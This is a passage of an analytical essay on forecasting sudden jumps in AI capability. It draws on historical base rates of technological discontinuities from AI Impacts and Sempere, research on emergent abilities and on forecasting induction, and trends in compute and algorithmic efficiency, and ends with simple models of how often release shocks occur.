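The ECI's formula allows a rough estimate of how steep this makes ARC-AGI-3. Fitting it to the first and last rows of the table of models gives a slope of about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for ARC-AGI-1. At a slope of 0.48, a score rises from 10% to 90% as the index rises nine points, which takes about eight months at the current trend. The same rise takes about a year and a half on ARC-AGI-1. The fit uses only two rows and treats an efficiency score as a probability, which isn't exactly right, but a slope near 0.48 would account for most of the rise since March.

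ARC Prize nevertheless calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". That description is fair for learning unfamiliar games from scratch. No earlier model had come close to Astra's score under the same conditions, and Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of objects and plans. But the broad indices don't support so strong a claim about the frontier as a whole. ARC Prize itself says that the games are closed and predictable in ways the real world is not, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

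### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sudden jumps in scores well before ARC-AGI-3. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. In one of their examples, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on adding and subtracting short numbers, and performance rose sharply at around 13 billion parameters.

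Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that researchers had created the jumps by their choice of metric. If an answer is scored only as right or wrong, every digit must be correct, so accuracy again follows the formula *p*ⁿ. When they counted the wrong digits instead, the same models improved smoothly. With enough test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. To demonstrate the effect, they produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks just by choosing a harsh enough metric.

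Wei answered that the all-or-nothing metric is often the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and gets little from an answer that is off by one digit. Zvi made the same argument about agents in his reply about Mythos Preview, where he said that sometimes only full success counts.

Both sides were partly right. When underlying progress is smooth, someone with a more sensitive measure could see a jump coming, but the jump still has real consequences if a system becomes useful only above a certain threshold. Some jumps, however, remain when the metric changes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 language models by Catherine Olsson and colleagues. In all the models with more than one layer, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of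 training. The researchers measured this ability on a continuous scale, so a right-or-wrong metric can't explain the rise.

Kendiukhov also reports that a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) is a better guide to its abilities than its size. Performance on some tasks stays at chance level until the loss falls below a certain value. Developers can predict loss quite well from training compute, so they should be able to predict when the next model will cross a known threshold. They can't do this for an ability no model has yet shown, because nobody knows its threshold.

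### Forecasting a jump before it happens

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, judged that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before a model's release do not reliably show how useful or risky it will be in practice. Several groups have tried to predict capabilities from smaller models. Shengding Hu and colleagues sampled enough answers from small models to measure success rates far below 1%, then extrapolated to larger models. Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong gave small models extra training on a task, which makes an ability appear earlier. They could sometimes predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have that ability.

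Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, attempts the stricter task of predicting when an ability will appear within a single training run. The ability is induction, the copying skill behind the abrupt change that Olsson's group found. After reading "blue kettle", a model with this skill predicts "kettle" when "blue" appears again. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous word. This component forms earlier in training, so Howe used its appearance as an early warning of induction.

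He trained 30 two-layer language models on an artificial language, varying only their random starting values. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, with about 15% of the run still to go, and it ranked the runs almost perfectly by when induction appeared (a correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it detected the change as it happened.

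For the blind tests, Howe fixed his rule and recorded it publicly before training any of the new models. The rule gave a 300-step window for each run. Induction appeared inside the window in all ten models with a wider network and in nine of the ten models trained on a different artificial language.

To check for false alarms, Howe trained models in which induction was blocked from developing, in some cases because they never saw repeated text. In the original experiment, the alarm did not go off for any of them. He then built a language in which looking at the previous word is useful in itself, and the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs. Also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms. Howe reports none in 33 blocked runs for the right version of the alarm, though with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

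The fixed window also failed when he changed the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability. But the alarm kept coming at about the same fraction of the way there:

$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

Howe noticed this only after looking at 80 runs. He then tested it blind on five new ones, and all five fell within the range he had set.

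This is careful work, and Howe publishes his failed predictions along with the successful ones. But it is one researcher's study of one simple skill, in models small enough to train on a single gaming graphics card, and he kept the record of his advance predictions himself. In larger public models of up to about a billion parameters, he confirmed only that the component appears before the skill. He had only one run for each configuration, so he couldn't test whether the component predicts when the skill appears in each run.

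Howe lists applicability to frontier models as "not established", for good reasons. Nobody knows which internal component appears before most abilities of concern, such as finding flaws in software or working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. A company trains its largest model once, so it has no set of near-identical runs for calibrating an alarm and no blocked runs for counting false alarms. It also changes its training methods between models, and a fixed rule is most likely to fail when those methods change.

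Even if the 1.19 rule held at that scale, it would give little notice. If an ability appeared on the last day of a 90-day training run, the warning would come around day 76. Two weeks is enough for a developer to schedule extra tests or tighten security, but investors and officials would benefit only if the developer told them.

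## How often technologies jump: the historical base rate

A forecaster with no early sign from inside a model can still start from a base rate, which here means how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 historical trends and reports 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress at once.

Sputnik's rocket, the R-7, produced one of these jumps. Its first successful test, in August 1957, put the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of trend. Sputnik's launch that October shocked Americans but does not appear among AI Impacts' jumps in altitude, so it departed less from trend on that measure than the R-7 test did on speed.

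### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. For each technology, they looked for a natural measure with a usable history, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data. They avoided measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because these could jump for uninteresting reasons.

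At each new record, they estimated what the earlier records would have led someone to expect. They usually assumed either a straight line or exponential growth, and took the average rate between two earlier points. If progress sped up, they started a new trend only after two fast points in a row. The size of a jump is then

$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{old record}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the old record}$$

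For exponential trends, the calculation uses the logarithms of the records. The George Washington Bridge in New York is a simple case. According to Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, the longest suspension span grew by 3.8 metres a year from 1826 to 1929. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over 130 years at the earlier rate.

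AI Impacts' formula measures a jump from the last record, while the months-ahead-of-trend method measures it from the trend line. If one record falls behind the trend line and the next returns to it, AI Impacts can count a jump where the other method finds none.

Many of the trends were too sparse or irregular to extrapolate with confidence. A researcher therefore called a jump "robust" if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of robust events, and the other totals come from the main investigation.

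| | Over ten years | Over a hundred years |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one jump, out of 38 | 20 | 15 |
| Trends with at least one robust jump | 16 | 12 |
| Events that caused the jumps | 63 | 29 |
| Events that caused robust jumps | 15 | 10 |

There are fewer events than jumps because one event can break several records. The ten events in the last cell are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

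Even some of these jumps depend on the choice of curve. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which made it some 400 years early if ships grow exponentially. But British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all ships, had been growing faster than exponentially. On the curve that best fits those warships, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

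### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

Explosives give the clearest large jump. The measure is the amount of TNT needed to match a kilogram of the explosive. By Grace's round figures, chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 in roughly a thousand years, which is one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945:

$$500 \times \log_2\frac{4500}{2} \approx 5{,}600 \text{ years}$$

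Using more detailed data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend.

Nuclear weapons were an enormous capability shock but apparently not a cost shock. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it replaced, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is divided among the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

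Penicillin does not appear to have caused a jump, though it looks like an equally good candidate. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) examined American deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015. The biggest departure from trend was a drop worth five years of progress in about 1940, two years before the United States had made enough penicillin to treat ten people. Something else must have started the fall, possibly a national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938, though AI Impacts finds the timing strange.

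The older treatment, arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it. But it took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days. It made treatment tolerable for a disease that was already curable, much as ChatGPT made an existing model easy to use, so most of the benefit would not appear on a graph of cure rates.

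### Why the result is a loose upper bound

Of the trends AI Impacts studied, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose cases where it expected to find jumps, so this share can't be applied to all technologies. It calls the result "a loose upper bound" on the frequency of such jumps in similar trends.

The researchers may also have missed some jumps, because they studied some trends for only part of their history. This error matters much less than the selection of technologies, which makes jumps look more common than they are. Estimating how common jumps are requires a list of technologies compiled by people who weren't thinking about jumps.

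### Sempere's fifty technologies

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took a list of 50 technologies that have their own history articles on Wikipedia, from aviation and radar to condoms and roller coasters. He judged each one mostly by reading its article. He decided that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, which is 24% of the technologies on the list.

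Fifty is a small sample, so even if the list were random and every judgement correct, the 95% interval would run from about 14% to 37%. The judgements are also debatable. One of the twelve is the type of transistor that made integrated circuits possible, invented in 1959. A reader discussing Sempere's list under *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a published debate about AI progress, objected that computation per dollar had improved at practically the same rate before and after the invention. Technologies with their own history article have also probably changed the world more than most, though AI is in that group too.

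Sempere guessed that closer investigation would confirm a third of his big jumps as large and robust, which is four technologies in fifty, or roughly 10%. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two projects had measured different stages of the selection process. AI Impacts' 32% is the share of *strong candidates* that passed every test, while Sempere had estimated the share of technologies that are strong candidates to begin with, so the two figures can be multiplied.

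The projects had eight cases in common. Sempere rated seven of them as plausibly big, and AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in three. If the same share of his twelve big jumps is real, about five of his fifty technologies jumped, or 10% again. This agreement rests on very few cases, as Sempere pointed out.

The AI Impacts researcher also worried that some categories on the list are very broad. Robotics, for example, contains hundreds of technologies, so at least one might jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere split his list into broad and narrow categories and found big jumps in 24% of the categories in each group. Medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad group (29% against 10%), so the worry was partly justified.

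### Why neither figure gives shocks per year

Both projects also published yearly rates. Across AI Impacts' trends, the average rate of large, robust jumps was 0.1% a year. Dividing the total number of jumps by the total years in all the trends gives about 0.02%. The second figure is lower because trends with thousands of years of poor data dominate it. Suppose one trend has a jump in 100 years and another has none in 5,000. The average of their two rates is 0.5% a year, but combining them gives one jump in 5,100 years, or about 0.02% a year.

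Sempere's estimate of about a 1% chance of a jump per year applies only to technologies that jump at some point. He based it on an average wait of 88 years, excluding printing and counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. With printing and each technology's full history included, the average wait was 1,055 years. For AI, he raised the estimates to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump, and a 2% chance per year if it does, but said he had no principled method for this adjustment.

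So the published rates run from 0.02% to 2% a year, a hundredfold range, before anyone has decided which measure of AI to apply them to. If each measure has a yearly chance *p* of a jump and someone watches *m* independent measures, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If each measure has a 0.1% chance of jumping in a given year, the chance that at least one jumps is 0.1% for one measure, 4% for the 41 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and 63% for a thousand measures. Real benchmarks rise and fall together, so the true chances for multiple measures would be lower. No fact about AI determines how many measures, *m*, to count, and Grace notes that anyone can define arbitrarily many similar trends.

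The base rate also depends on whether jumps are counted per record or per year. About 1.4% of new data points in AI Impacts' trends were large, robust jumps. At that rate, a measure with six records a year would have an 8% chance of such a jump each year, eighty times the average yearly rate.

The 8% figure makes no sense for AI because it counts jumps equal to a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. The ECI frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so a hundred-year jump would be 1,400 points, on a scale where GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, so a hundred years of progress at that average rate was about 11 centimetres. Six months of progress on the ECI is seven points, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and matters far more to people at the time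 than an extra 11 centimetres of height. No AI release since 2020 comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on a broad index. AlphaGo is a possible exception in Go, if the largest estimate of its lead is right.

A reader of Sempere's essay raised the more basic objection that, with enough searching through archives, almost anything looks continuous on some graph, and that such a graph doesn't help the people who are surprised. The reader asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' perspective. The objection is right about expectation shocks, because a base rate of technological jumps would leave out ChatGPT, which shocked people without a jump, and would count a jump in an obscure measure that nobody noticed.

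### Should AI jump more than other technologies?

The historical base rate is only a starting point if AI differs from earlier technologies such as bridges and explosives. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks it mostly doesn't differ. He argues that progress is usually gradual in fields with a lot of money and many competitors, because somebody has already made the easy improvements. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* similarly suggests that progress is gradual because people search hard for improvements in what they care about most and usually find many small ones.

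The historical trends offer some support. AI Impacts sorted them by how closely each measure matches what people wanted from the technology.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps over ten years | Jumps over a hundred years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as the size of ships | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
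| Others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The Paris Gun shows how a feature can jump. It was built to frighten Parisians and fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. Perhaps other armies could have built one but had no use for it. But the table exaggerates the contrast. Buildings and ships seem to account for at least half of the jumps in its top row, and several of the building trends overlap. Six trends in product performance are also too few to establish a rule.

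Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for many years that sudden progress is likely, including in a long debate with Christiano in 2021. He and others who hold this view have several mechanisms in mind.

Thresholds are the best documented cause of jumps. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed for an ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross the Atlantic and so didn't affect the record for crossing it. Aeroplanes then improved in both speed and range, and when one had enough range to cross, in 1919, it did so about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts measures this as a jump of 351 years of progress at the previous rate, though neither speed nor range had to jump to produce it. Grace thinks people watching rockets could have predicted the missile jump of 1957 in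 the same way, because any missile with enough range to cross the ocean has to travel thousands of miles an hour.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) answers the threshold argument with an example about guns. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most things people can.) Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but the price rises so much that value for money hardly changes.

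Nuclear weapons fit this example, since their power jumped but their cost-effectiveness apparently did not. But the reply only helps someone who cares about value for money. A nuclear bomb is no less dangerous to a city because TNT would have cost the attacker about as much for the same damage. For military and security purposes, a jump in raw capability can be all that matters.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's own nuclear analogy is about something else, a pile of uranium going critical. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split, on average, *k* more atoms, so after *g* rounds one split has become *k*<sup>*g*</sup>. After a thousand rounds, a *k* of 0.99 leaves practically nothing and a *k* of 1.01 gives about 21,000. An engineer who adds uranium steadily therefore gets almost no reaction at first and then a runaway one. In the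 analogy, AI becomes good enough at AI research that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate the world, so it takes a specific argument to show that this one would.

Another possibility is that present systems lack an idea needed for general intelligence, and finding it could bring a great deal of progress at once. One participant in the 2021 discussion understood Yudkowsky to believe that general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks do, as nuclear energy differs from chemical energy. AI Impacts answers that people have found many simple, valuable ideas before and that jumps have still been rare. That is a fair reply to someone who expects a jump merely because intelligence might be simple, but it gives little evidence about whether present systems are missing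 something.

A surge in spending can also break a trend. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and most physicists had not thought a bomb plausible until about 1939. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* raises the possibility that the money came because a jump was already visible, in which case spending was not an independent cause. For AI, a reader of Sempere's essay considered a secret trillion-dollar project at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million. At the rate spending on computation was then growing, this ten-thousandfold increase equalled slightly under four years of progress. An increase that large would be harder to fund now, because if the largest project already costs $1 billion, ten thousand times as much is $10 trillion.

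Much of the disagreement about numbers comes from asking different questions. Sempere objected that his 24% was far above the 5% mentioned in the Christiano–Yudkowsky debate. Both figures could be right, because his covers a technology's whole history and the 5% was for a jump at one particular point, when AI reaches about human level.

### What AI has added since 2020

AI Impacts' data contain only two AI trends, both from before 2020. Chess programs were never more than about five years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead at most, measured against a trend with two years of history.

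GPT-3 is the first disputed case after those. Sempere thought it might have been a jump for language models. Others replied that its error in predicting text had fallen just as OpenAI's scaling law implied. It is less clear whether its size was a jump. The largest language model had grown from 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion in about a year, and GPT-3 reached 175 billion about four months later. That put it seven or eight months ahead of the earlier trend in size, but there was no visible jump in prediction error, the measure OpenAI was trying to improve.

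Christiano's view has held up well on broad measures since then. Record-setting reasoning models have stayed close to the ECI's trend line, and even the seven-month lead that Epoch AI found for Claude Mythos Preview in cyber skills would have been too small for AI Impacts to report. This is roughly what one would expect when several rich companies compete for the same scores.

Results on narrow measures, such as the Firefox test and ARC-AGI-3, have jumped, which is closer to what the other side expects. But steady progress towards a threshold can explain both jumps, as it explains the transatlantic flight, so they don't contradict Christiano's account of the underlying skill.

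Reasoning models are the best evidence for a missing ingredient. GPT-4.5's distance from the two ECI trend lines gives a rough estimate of how much reasoning added. If conventional models were improving by about 8 points a year, reasoning had put the frontier in February 2025 roughly a year ahead of where conventional models would have been. That is a large gain for one idea, but it was spread over several releases and is a tenth of AI Impacts' minimum for a discontinuity.

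Grace noticed that jumps often coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. In AI, the two have so far occurred separately. The ECI began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024, without any single model scoring far above the trend. Mythos Preview was a jump for Anthropic, but the company's public models mostly kept improving at the old rate afterward.

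None of this tests Yudkowsky's analogy directly, because a pile just below the critical point also shows no runaway reaction. Christiano has said that he predicts smooth progress, not safety. Neutron counts can, however, warn that a pile is nearly critical. Below the critical point, each stray neutron sets off a chain that averages 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, which is 10 at a *k* of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used such counts in 1942 to predict when their pile would go critical. The nearest equivalent for AI is a measurement of how much AI systems speed up the research that improves them, such as Anthropic's rough estimate for Mythos Preview.

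## Predicting the frequency of shocks from compute, algorithms and talent

Base rates drawn from ships and explosives leave out what people know about AI. AI progress depends on how much computing power developers use, how efficient their methods are and who does the research, and forecasters can measure all three to some extent. These measurements help to predict how fast AI will improve over the next year or two, but they are much less useful for predicting how often a release will shock people, because that depends on departures from the trend and on what companies decide to release.

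### Compute and data centres

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Runs much larger than that need enormous buildings. A gigawatt data centre, which draws as much power as roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Power contracts, planning documents and satellite photographs usually reveal such a project long before anyone trains a model there. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. An H100 has a rated speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If a developer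 achieves a third of that on every chip for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), Colossus 2 performs

$$1.5\times10^{6} \times \tfrac{1}{3}\times10^{15} \times 8.64\times10^{6} \approx 4.3\times10^{27} \text{ operations}$$

This is about nine times Grok 4's training compute. The same calculation for Hyperion gives about 21 times, so anyone can already predict that a run of that size should be possible by early 2028. The calculation gives only an order of magnitude, not the timing of runs, because a company may use much of a site to serve customers rather than train models, or may spread one run across several sites.

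Growth in compute may also slow. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. Beyond about nine months, a developer would probably do better to start later with newer chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

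The supply of chips sets a looser limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year unless the largest developers take a bigger share. They have some room to do so. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced laboratories together probably used less than half. But a company that starts with an eighth of the world's supply and doubles its share every year would have all of it after three years.

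Epoch AI has also projected how many models will pass given compute thresholds up to 2030. The projection depends on spending on the largest training run, the number of models released each year, and how many of them come close to the largest in compute. This is the closest that compute data come to a forecast of how often shocks will occur, but it counts large models, which don't reliably cause shocks.

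In Epoch AI's list of model scores, the three training runs with the largest published compute estimates are those of Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. None of them took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 took the lead with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's compute, although the figures for both models are speculative. Most of the recent leaders have no public compute estimate. A new data centre is therefore a good early sign that someone could train a much larger model, but it is a poor guide to whether that model will be better than everyone else's.

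### Algorithmic efficiency: threefold or sixtyfold?

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ far more than estimates of compute. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI examined how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They concluded that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold improvement each year. The highest estimates are around sixtyfold a year.

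The high estimates mostly measure catching up, which is how quickly other developers match a score with less compute after someone has first reached it with a lot. Followers know that the score is attainable, can read any published methods, and can train on text written by stronger models, so they can improve much faster than the leader did.

The choice of models also matters a great deal. If an earlier model used compute *C₁*, and a later one reached a similar score with *C₂* after *t* years, then the yearly gain is

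$$\left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{1/t}$$

Applying this to four pairs from Epoch AI's list gives:

| Earlier model (ECI) | Later model (ECI) | Months between | Saving in compute | Implied yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (125.8) | Alibaba's Qwen2-72B (125.4) | 15 | 7-fold | 5-fold |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (149.7) | 9 | 7-fold | 15-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | DeepSeek-V3 (133.0) | 6 | 8-fold | 58-fold |
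| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | Microsoft's Phi-4 (131.0) | 6 | 29-fold | More than 1,000-fold |

Nobody thinks efficiency really improves a thousandfold a year. Phi-4 is a small model that Microsoft trained largely on text generated by other models, and the compute figures for the earlier models are guesses by outsiders. The scores are also uncertain by several points. A careful estimate would use many models instead of one pair, but would still depend on which models the analyst included and how large a lead the first developer had.

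This uncertainty carries over to cost shocks. DeepSeek-V3 used about an eighth of Sonnet's estimated compute and came out six months later. Whether it was early depends on how fast one thinks efficiency was already improving:

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Time the trend needs for an eightfold saving | DeepSeek-V3's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 23 months | 17 months |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 5 months |
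| 60-fold | 6 months | None |

V3 was a large shock if costs were falling threefold a year, but on trend if they were falling sixtyfold. Dario Amodei argued that V3 was on trend by assuming a fourfold yearly fall and rating V3 below Sonnet. Until researchers narrow this range, a forecaster can get almost any number of cost shocks by choosing the trend.

An average rate can also hide how unevenly the gains arrived. Ho's group estimated the total improvement from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace it to particular innovations by removing them one at a time from small models and measuring how much compute each had saved. Together with others from the literature, these innovations accounted for less than a 100-fold improvement. Most of the remainder that they could explain came from the switch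 from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Another large gain came from the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of training text.

Even if a few ideas account for most of the progress, they won't necessarily produce a few large shocks with quiet years between them, because a big idea can spread its effect over many releases. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of compute, so it was modest when Google published the design in 2017 and became enormous only as developers built larger models.

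Reasoning looks like the next idea on this list, and its effect arrived much faster. That makes about three very large improvements in twelve years, or one every four years. Three is too few to support a forecast, and the count depends on which ideas are classed as large rather than medium-sized.

### Researchers and AI-assisted research

People come up with these ideas, so the number of researchers might help predict how often they appear. Economists have mostly studied how researchers affect the average pace of progress. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Because each improvement was harder to find than the last, the growing workforce kept progress steady but did not make jumps more common.

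Team size doesn't predict shocks any better. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer and 15 to 20 worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, while far larger groups have produced nothing comparable.

In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers had never left China to study or work. American officials who thought a leading Chinese laboratory would need people trained abroad might have been less surprised by *who* built R1 if they had known this. But a study of one successful company can't show whether such teams regularly produce shocks, because it leaves out similar teams that produced none.

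AI systems now do some AI research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at customer prices. That can't continue for long, because a year of monthly doubling is a 4,096-fold increase. Usage is also a poor measure of results, and even a large productivity gain may speed up overall progress by much less, as Anthropic estimated for Claude Mythos Preview.

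*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* nevertheless calls the acceleration of AI research by AI the leading indicator most relevant to possible discontinuities. It recommends that governments revisit their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, and that laboratories measure this themselves, since outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs. I think this is sensible advice about what to watch, but it doesn't tell us how often shocks will occur. Estimating that would require several past episodes in which research sped up, and a count of the jumps that followed.

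None of these findings links talent to the frequency of shocks, so for now a forecast should account for talent only through its effect on the average speed of progress.

### Illustration (a): how often a release lands six months ahead

Simple arithmetic can show what a forecast of the frequency of shocks would depend on, even without a theory of what causes them. The two models in this section are illustrations, and I chose round numbers for their inputs.

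Suppose the best ECI score rises by 15 points a year and seven releases a year set a new record, about the actual rate since early 2024. Each record lands a little above or below the trend line, and these deviations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A release that is six months early is then 7.5 points above the line. The expected number of such releases per year is

$$7 \times \left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{7.5}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

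where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations. The answer depends almost entirely on σ:

| Standard deviation | Releases three months ahead | Releases six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 points | Once in 440 years | Once in 30 billion years |
| 2.5 points | Once in 2 years | Once in 106 years |
| 2.8 points | Once in 19 months | Once in 39 years |
| 4 points | Once in 10 months | Once in 5 years |

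The smallest value, 1.1, is roughly the scatter around a straight line fitted to the records since September 2024. It is too small for forecasting because the line was fitted after the scores were known. Epoch AI's prediction band for a new record, which reaches 4.6 points above the line, implies about 2.8. A forecaster who also doubts the slope of the line might reasonably use 4. A difference of 1.5 points, which is much less than the uncertainty in any one model's score, is therefore enough to change the expected frequency of a shock from less than once in a lifetime to about once every four years.

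Counting past shocks can't yet settle which of the larger values is right. None of the thirteen records in Epoch AI's trend was six months ahead of the line. Even with a standard deviation of 4, the chance of seeing no such lead in thirteen records is about two in three.

The normal distribution is doubtful because it makes extreme values very rare, and large deviations should be more common if a few big ideas produce most of the progress. Substituting a distribution with the same standard deviation but fatter tails (Student's *t* with four degrees of freedom) cuts the wait for a six-month lead from 106 years to about 22 if the standard deviation is 2.5, and from 30 billion years to about 450 if it is 1.1. Figures that change this much with an assumption nobody can check shouldn't guide policy.

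The model also treats each release as independent, which is clearly wrong. Successive models from one company share training methods and sometimes the same underlying network, so a breakthrough improves several of them. This bunches early releases together without changing their average number per year. For example, if they always came in pairs, an average of one every five years would mean one pair every ten years. A very high score also makes the next record harder to set, and other companies may need months to catch up.

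The trend can also change. The April 2024 speed-up, which Epoch AI puts at 90%, corresponds here to a rise from 7.9 points a year to 15. A year after such a change, a model on the new trend scores about seven points above the old line, or nearly eleven months ahead of it. Forecasts based on the old line are then badly wrong, even without any sudden jump. In the few years the index covers, the change in trend has caused more error than any single release.

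### Illustration (b): how often progress crosses a threshold

Smooth progress can still shock people when it crosses a threshold that matters to them, as Mythos Preview's cyber skills did. Suppose these thresholds lie scattered at random along the index, with an average of one in every 15 points. If the best score rises by *r* points in a year, the chance that it crosses at least one is

$$1-e^{-r/15}$$

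The chance is 63% at 15 points a year, up from 41% at the earlier rate of 7.9. Nearly doubling the speed of progress raises the yearly chance by only about half, partly because some of the extra crossings fall in years that would have had one anyway.

Faster progress makes threshold shocks more common but six-month leads rarer. At the slower rate of 7.9 points a year, a release is six months ahead if it scores only about four points above the line. With a standard deviation of 2.5, that happens once in two and a half years instead of once in 106 years.

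The spacing of the thresholds matters too. In each row below, progress crosses the same number of thresholds on average:

| How the thresholds lie | Yearly chance at 15 points a year | Yearly chance at 7.9 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 15 points apart | 100% | 53% |
| Scattered at random | 63% | 41% |
| In bunches of three | 28% | 16% |

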